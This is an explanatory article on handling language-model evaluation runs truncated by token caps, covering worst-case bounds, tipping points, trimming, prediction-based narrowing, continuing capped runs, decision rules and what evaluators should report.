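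All nine models wrote much longer responses to the special prompts than to ordinary ones. Most responses that reached the 5,000-token cap were to two of the nine sets. Responses to the other seven more often stopped between 1,000 tokens and the cap.

Feiglin and colleagues describe saturation on ordinary requests as low at all three thresholds. That can't be true of GPT-5 at 1,000 tokens. Its responses to ordinary requests averaged 1,933 tokens and the cap was 5,000, so at least 23% must have passed 1,000. Passing a threshold may indicate a problem in one model but be normal for another. A response at the cap is 16 times as long as Claude Sonnet's average reply, but less than three times as long as GPT-5's.

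A model can reach the cap simply by following instructions, because many of the prompts ask for more text than 5,000 tokens can hold. For those prompts, the saturation rate measures how much a user can make the service spend on generation, not whether the model can stop on its own.

Refusals aren't always short. On some prompts, several models, including GPT-5, produced responses that a grader classed as refusals but that ran almost to the cap. Some included an apology that the task was too long, then continued for thousands of tokens anyway. The grader also counted doing only part of the task as a refusal, so not all of these were refusals in the ordinary sense. But an evaluator who records only whether the model refused would miss how many tokens such responses used.

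Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to be concise. It shortened responses to most of the special prompts, but its effect on ordinary requests varied widely between models. GPT-5's average response became 29% shorter, and the share of responses that fully answered the request barely changed (93.2% without the reminder, 94.2% with it). Gemini 2.5 Flash's average response fell from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of full answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. A developer who reduces the cap rate this way needs to check whether the shorter responses still fully answer the request.

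The experiment counted tokens and did not test a busy shared service, so the effect on other users is inferred. It also can't show what the same prompts would cost without a cap, because the average length it recorded is only a lower limit on the uncapped average. If a product stops every response at 5,000 tokens, the cost of each one has a known maximum.

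## When an interval is narrow enough to decide something

The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. *CleanScore* had this problem when it compared published and reworded questions with responses capped at 320 tokens. OLMo-2-7B hit the cap on 25.3% of its responses, and the bounds on the difference ran from −24.5 to +25.8 points. Phi-3-mini hit it on only 11.3%, but the bounds still ran from −9.8 to +12.5. Medical statisticians make the same complaint, and *A graphical sensitivity analysis for clinical trials with nonignorable missing binary outcome* calls extreme-case analysis "rarely conclusive".

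The extremes can also be implausible, like the 28% harm rate in the example of 200 risky requests.

Defenders of bounds reply that the width shows how much went unmeasured. An evaluator who finds 28% absurd presumably has a reason, and can state it as an assumption and calculate a narrower interval. Otherwise, evaluators may publish what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", exact but contradictory results based on different assumptions. For example, one evaluator reports that Model A leads Model B by 10 points, while another uses the same records and reports that it trails by 6.5.

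A wide interval can still settle a question if the threshold lies outside it:

| Question | Interval | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does Model A score at least 50%? | 60% to 85% | Yes |
| Does Model A score at least 70%? | 60% to 85% | Undecided |
| Is the harm rate below 30%? | 3% to 28% | Yes |
| Is the harm rate at most 5%? | 3% to 28% | Undecided |
| Does Model A beat Model B? | −11.5 to +18.5 points | Undecided |

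The complaint is therefore fair for close comparisons when many runs are capped, but it is weak when few are. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic at several caps. At 512 tokens, the model scored 92.04% and 3.0% of responses were truncated, so letting them finish could move the score by at most 3 points either way. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18% and only 0.2% were truncated, which is too few to matter for most purposes.

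### How bad would the capped runs have to be?

When the threshold falls inside the interval, the evaluator can calculate the tipping point, the average score among capped runs at which the conclusion changes. A 5% limit on 200 requests allows 10 harmful responses. The completed responses include 6, so the model exceeds the limit if more than 4 of the 50 capped ones (8%) would have been harmful. For any threshold t, the tipping point is

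μ0* = (t − (1 − π)μ1) / π,

which here is (0.05 − 0.03)/0.25 = 0.08. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the capped runs can't change the conclusion.

Readers then only have to judge whether a harm rate above 8% among capped responses is plausible, which is easier than choosing an exact rate. Here it is plausible, since 8% is only twice the 4% rate among completed responses. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, capped responses to harmful requests did worse than completed ones by at least 8 percentage points. A gap of 8 points would give this model a harm rate of 12% on capped responses and 6% overall.

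In *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, Liublinska and Rubin trace the method to a 2009 paper by Yan and colleagues. The method is now common in clinical trials, where it also depends on judging what is plausible. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) finds it most useful when the scenario at the tipping point has a clear clinical meaning.

When sampling error is included, milder assumptions about the missing data can overturn a conclusion. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* simulates a patient survey in which a treatment's estimated benefit lost statistical significance once non-responders in the treatment group were about 4.7 points worse than predicted, and disappeared at 7.2 points. In the harm example, even 50 harmless capped responses would be weak evidence that the rate on new requests is below 5%,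 because a true rate of exactly 5% would produce six or fewer harmful responses in 200 requests about 12% of the time.

Comparing two models involves two unknowns, so the tipping point becomes a line. Let x be the number of Model A's 50 capped runs that would have been correct, and y the number of Model B's 10. A has 120 known correct answers and B has 133, so A leads if

120 + x > 133 + y, or x > 13 + y.

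To lead, A needs 14 of its capped runs to have been correct if none of B's would have been, and 24 if all 10 of B's would have been. If an evaluator assumes the same success rate for both models' capped runs, A leads when that rate is above 32.5%.

*A graphical sensitivity analysis for clinical trials with nonignorable missing binary outcome* proposes plotting every possible combination. A leads in 352 of the 561 combinations here. They aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean A has a 63% chance of being better.

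### Assumptions that narrow the interval

White (2011) recommends expressing the untestable assumption as the value of one parameter, then varying that value over a plausible range. For capped runs, the natural parameter is the difference between μ0 and μ1.

The mildest useful assumption for accuracy is that capped runs would have done no better on average than completed ones. Then

(1 − π)μ1 ≤ θ ≤ μ1.

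Model A's interval shrinks from 60–85% to 60–80%, and Model B's to 66.5–70%. The lower end of each new interval is the score when unfinished generations count as zero, and the upper end is the mean over completed generations. A's lead could still be anything from −10 to +13.5 points, so this assumption doesn't determine which model ranks higher.

The evidence on accuracy mostly supports it, and *CleanScore*'s reruns with a 768-token cap also suggest it. With greedy decoding, the higher cap should change only the responses that the lower cap cut off. The table covers the 200 published questions, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

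| Model | Correct among responses that finished within 320 tokens | Cut off at 320 tokens | Additional correct answers at 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 144 of 151 (95%) | 49 | 29 (59% of those cut off) |
| Phi-3-mini | 164 of 179 (92%) | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 95 of 174 (55%) | 26 | 2 (8%) |

These figures assume that no truncated response had already earned credit and that the extra correct answers came only from longer responses. The reruns also accepted answers in a boxed format, so some of the gain may have come from the grading. If so, the capped responses did even worse than the table shows.

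The same assumption is unsafe for harm rates, because it would mean that capped responses are no more harmful than completed ones. It gives 3% to 4%, comfortably within the limit, but Wang and colleagues' audit points the other way. Assuming that capped responses are at least as harmful as completed ones gives

μ1 ≤ θ ≤ (1 − π)μ1 + π,

or 4% to 28%. That is easier to defend but doesn't show that the model meets the 5% limit.

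An evaluator can also assume that μ0 is within δ of μ1, in either direction. Because θ = μ1 + π(μ0 − μ1), the interval becomes

μ1 − πδ ≤ θ ≤ μ1 + πδ,

as long as μ0 stays between 0 and 1. With δ = 20 points, Model A's average is between 75% and 85%. Medical researchers have used a similar approach. A graph in *A simple method for analyzing data from a randomized trial* shows an estimate that assumes missing at random, the same estimate shifted by the largest expected bias, and the worst and best cases.

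Choosing δ is hard because the gaps estimated earlier range from about 9 points to at least 78. If δ is 47 points, the largest gap in the table above, Model A's interval is 68% to 85%. It narrows to 68% to 80% if we also assume that the model's capped runs did no better than its completed ones.

Sometimes only some of the missing scores need worst-case treatment. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) derives bounds for cases where researchers don't know what share that is. In an evaluation, the stopping reasons often show it. If a server failure unrelated to the tasks had caused 20 of Model A's 50 missing scores, those 20 would average about 80%, like the completed runs. Only the other 30 would need worst-case treatment, and the interval would be 68% to 83%. When the cap caused all 50, this narrower interval isn't justified.

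### Trimming the group that finished more often

In an experiment that compares two conditions, the treatment may affect how many outcomes are missing. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) deals with this problem in a study of Job Corps, a residential training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. Evaluators had assigned applicants at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job. Employed participants and employed controls were therefore not necessarily comparable.

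Lee assumed that the programme could affect each person's employment in only one direction. If more participants than controls have jobs, the extra workers are people who work only because of the programme. Nobody knows which participants they are, so Lee removed that many from the top of the participants' wage distribution to get the lower bound, and from the bottom to get the upper bound. These bounds apply to the programme's effect on the wages of people who would have had a job either way.

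The same method can be used to test whether an instruction to reason briefly improves accuracy. Suppose an evaluator assigns 400 prompts at random to two groups of 200:

| | Ended | Correct | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 150 | 120 | 60% to 85% |
| With the instruction | 180 | 140 | 70% to 80% |

If the instruction never causes a run to hit the cap when it would otherwise have finished, about 30 of the 180 completed runs finished only because of the instruction. Removing 30 runs leaves 110 correct out of 150 (73.3%) if all 30 were correct, and 140 out of 150 (93.3%) if all were wrong. The score without the instruction was 80%, so the effect on runs that would have finished either way is between −6.7 and +13.3 points. The worst-case range for all prompts is −15 to +20 points. In general, if q1 is the higher completion rate and q0 the lower, the evaluator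 trims a share (q1 − q0)/q1 of the completed runs in the group that finished more often.

The narrower range describes only the prompts that the model would finish under both conditions, and these prompts are probably the easier ones. It can't be used as an estimate of θ.

The one-direction assumption is also doubtful for token caps. When Cochran ran the same model at two temperatures, each setting finished about 30 problems that the other didn't. Two different models are even less likely to satisfy the assumption. If their cap rates were equal, there would be nothing to trim, and the method would give a single number even if the models had finished different prompts.

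In Lee's study, trimming narrowed the bounds considerably. Ninety weeks after assignment, the estimated effect on wages was between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no recorded wage. The range was probably this narrow because the two groups' employment rates were then almost equal. At the end of the four-year follow-up, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%, while the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

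### Narrowing bounds with imperfect predictions

Another model can read a run and predict whether its answer will be right. Filling in the missing scores with these predictions would require them to be accurate, or at least unbiased. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, use such predictions without requiring either. They call a prediction F a weak shadow variable if, among cases with the same true score and recorded features, it has the same distribution whether or not the score is missing:

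P(F | Y, X, R = 0) = P(F | Y, X, R = 1).

Suppose a grader reads the start of each of Model A's runs and marks it "promising" or "unpromising". It marks 96 of the 120 correct runs promising (80%) and 9 of the 30 wrong ones (30%). It also marks 25 of the 50 capped runs promising. If the condition holds, the capped runs that would have been correct also have an 80% chance of that mark, and the others have a 30% chance. Then

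0.8μ0 + 0.3(1 − μ0) = 0.5,

so μ0 is 40% and θ is 70%. The grader makes many mistakes, but the completed runs show how often it makes each kind.

With more than two possible scores, a simple mark usually narrows μ0 only to a range. Suppose runs can earn 0, 0.5 or 1, and their chances of being marked promising are 20%, 50% and 90% respectively. If half the capped runs are marked promising, all the capped runs could be worth 0.5, for an average of 50%. Or about 43% of them could be worth 1 and the rest 0, for an average of about 43%. Every other mixture that fits has an average between those two, so μ0 is between about 43% and 50%.

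Chen and colleagues find such ranges with a pair of linear programs, which search for the lowest and highest value of a total subject to linear constraints. Let α(f, y) be the share of all cases with prediction f and an observed score of y, and let β(f) be the share with prediction f and a missing score. The unknown w(y) is the number of missing cases for every observed case with score y. The programs minimise and maximise

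θ = Σ y · α(y) · (1 + w(y)),

where α(y) is the total of α(f, y) over all predictions. The constraints are w(y) ≥ 0 and, for each f,

Σ α(f, y)w(y) = β(f), summed over y.

If recorded features matter, the researchers solve the programs separately for each group of similar cases and average the results. They can also relax the main condition by letting the odds of a missing score vary with the prediction by a factor of up to eᵖ. A larger p gives a wider interval.

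The method's predictions reduced the average interval width by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23, in an experiment on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues had language models simulate which customers would leave a rating, then hid the other ratings. The predictions were only modestly correlated with the ratings, with average correlations between 0.29 and 0.39.

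No generation in this experiment hit a token cap, and the main condition may fail if one does. A grader that sees an unfinished ending can tell that the run was capped. Showing the grader only the first 1,000 tokens of every run would remove that clue, but slow reasoning that would eventually reach the right answer may look unpromising early on. The grader would then score capped runs too harshly, and μ0 would be too low. The evaluator can check for this by letting some capped runs finish.

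### Letting capped runs finish

Continuing the capped runs narrows the interval without any assumption about their scores. Suppose the evaluator resumes all 50 capped responses to the risky requests with a higher cap. Thirty of them finish, including 1 that is harmful, and the other 20 reach the new cap. The evaluator now has 7 known harmful responses and 20 unknowns, so the harm rate is between 7/200 and 27/200, or 3.5% to 13.5%, compared with 3% to 28% before.

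Whether the model exceeds the 5% limit is still undecided. It now does if more than 3 of the remaining 20 would be harmful, which raises the tipping point from 8% to 15%.

The evaluator may not need to finish every run. In the original example, a fifth harmful response among the 50 would put the model over the limit. If 46 finished without harm, the other 4 couldn't put it over, even if all were harmful. If the question is only about these 200 requests, the evaluator can stop in either case.

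If continuing every capped run would take too much compute, the evaluator can continue a random sample and estimate the harm rate from it. Suppose the evaluator continues 20 of the 50, all 20 finish, and 1 is harmful. The estimated harm rate among capped responses is 5%, and the overall estimate is 4.25%. With 95% confidence, at most 9 of the 50 are harmful, which puts the overall rate at no more than 7.5%. Any sampled runs that reach the new cap still need worst-case bounds. The sample has to be random because picking runs that seem close to finishing would favour the quick ones.

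Replacing a capped run with a new generation, rather than continuing it, can inflate the average. Suppose 75% of runs on a prompt finish within the cap and 90% of those are correct, while only 20% of the capped runs would eventually be correct. The true average is 72.5%. If the evaluator replaces each capped run with a new attempt that has enough tokens to finish, the replacement is correct 72.5% of the time instead of 20%. The reported average rises to about 86% because only the capped runs, which were less likely to be correct, were retried.

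Rerunning every prompt avoids this bias, but the results will then differ from the first set partly because of ordinary variation between attempts. In Chakma and colleagues' study, this variation was at least as large as the effect of raising the cap.

The cleanest approach is to generate each run once with the highest feasible cap and apply lower caps afterwards, as in *Positions Are Not Facts* and the Qwen runs by Gao and colleagues.

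### Choosing while the interval is undecided

Manski argues that researchers should combine bounds with a reasonable rule for deciding under uncertainty, instead of picking one of the possible values and treating it as true. If the evaluator still can't tell whether the model meets the limit, they have three main options.

The most cautious option is to act on the worst case. If the bounds put the harm rate between 3.5% and 13.5%, the developer treats it as 13.5% and doesn't release the model. This suits severe or irreversible harms, but it can block a model because of a few unfinished responses.

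Another option is to minimise the largest regret, which is how much worse a choice could turn out than the best alternative. Suppose releasing the model does more good than harm below 5% and more harm than good above it, in proportion to the distance from 5%. The largest regret is 8.5 points for releasing it and 1.5 for holding it back, so this rule favours holding it back. With an interval of 3% to 6%, the largest regrets are 1 point for releasing and 2 for holding back, so this rule favours release, while the worst-case rule still doesn't. If each point above 5% matters three times as much as each point below it, the regrets become 3 and 2, and the rule favours holding back.

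These two rules also rank Models A and B differently. Model B has the better worst case, 66.5% compared with 60%. But B could score up to 18.5 points below A, while A could score at most 11.5 points below B, so choosing A has the smaller maximum regret. Neither rule shows which model is better.

The third option is to postpone the decision and measure more. This makes sense if the possible harm from a wrong choice outweighs the expense of continuing the capped runs. It is usually the best option when a release can wait a day and the runs can be resumed.

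### What to report

Evaluators have to save the necessary records from the start. The original data release described in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) kept at most 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on the script, and left out stopping reasons. Of 4,128 saved answers, 554 were exactly at the limit for their model. Nobody could tell how many generations had been truncated until the researchers ran the models again and recorded why each response stopped.

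A useful report includes:

- **The outcome and the rule for capped runs**, preferably fixed in advance. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set the rules for missing data before formal collection and did not use worst-case values for quantities with no upper limit.
- **The cap and the number of planned, completed and capped runs** for each model and type of task, with the stopping reasons and run lengths.
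- **The number of usable results behind each measure.** *Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports this coverage for its label-change rates.
- **The worst-case bounds and the tipping point** for any threshold or ranking that matters, with sampling error.
- **Any narrower interval**, with the assumption behind it and the evidence for that assumption.
- **How the evaluator followed up capped runs**, including the new cap, how many runs it still stopped, and whether they were continuations or fresh attempts.
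- **The grader's own cap rate**, if the grader is a language model, as in the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues.
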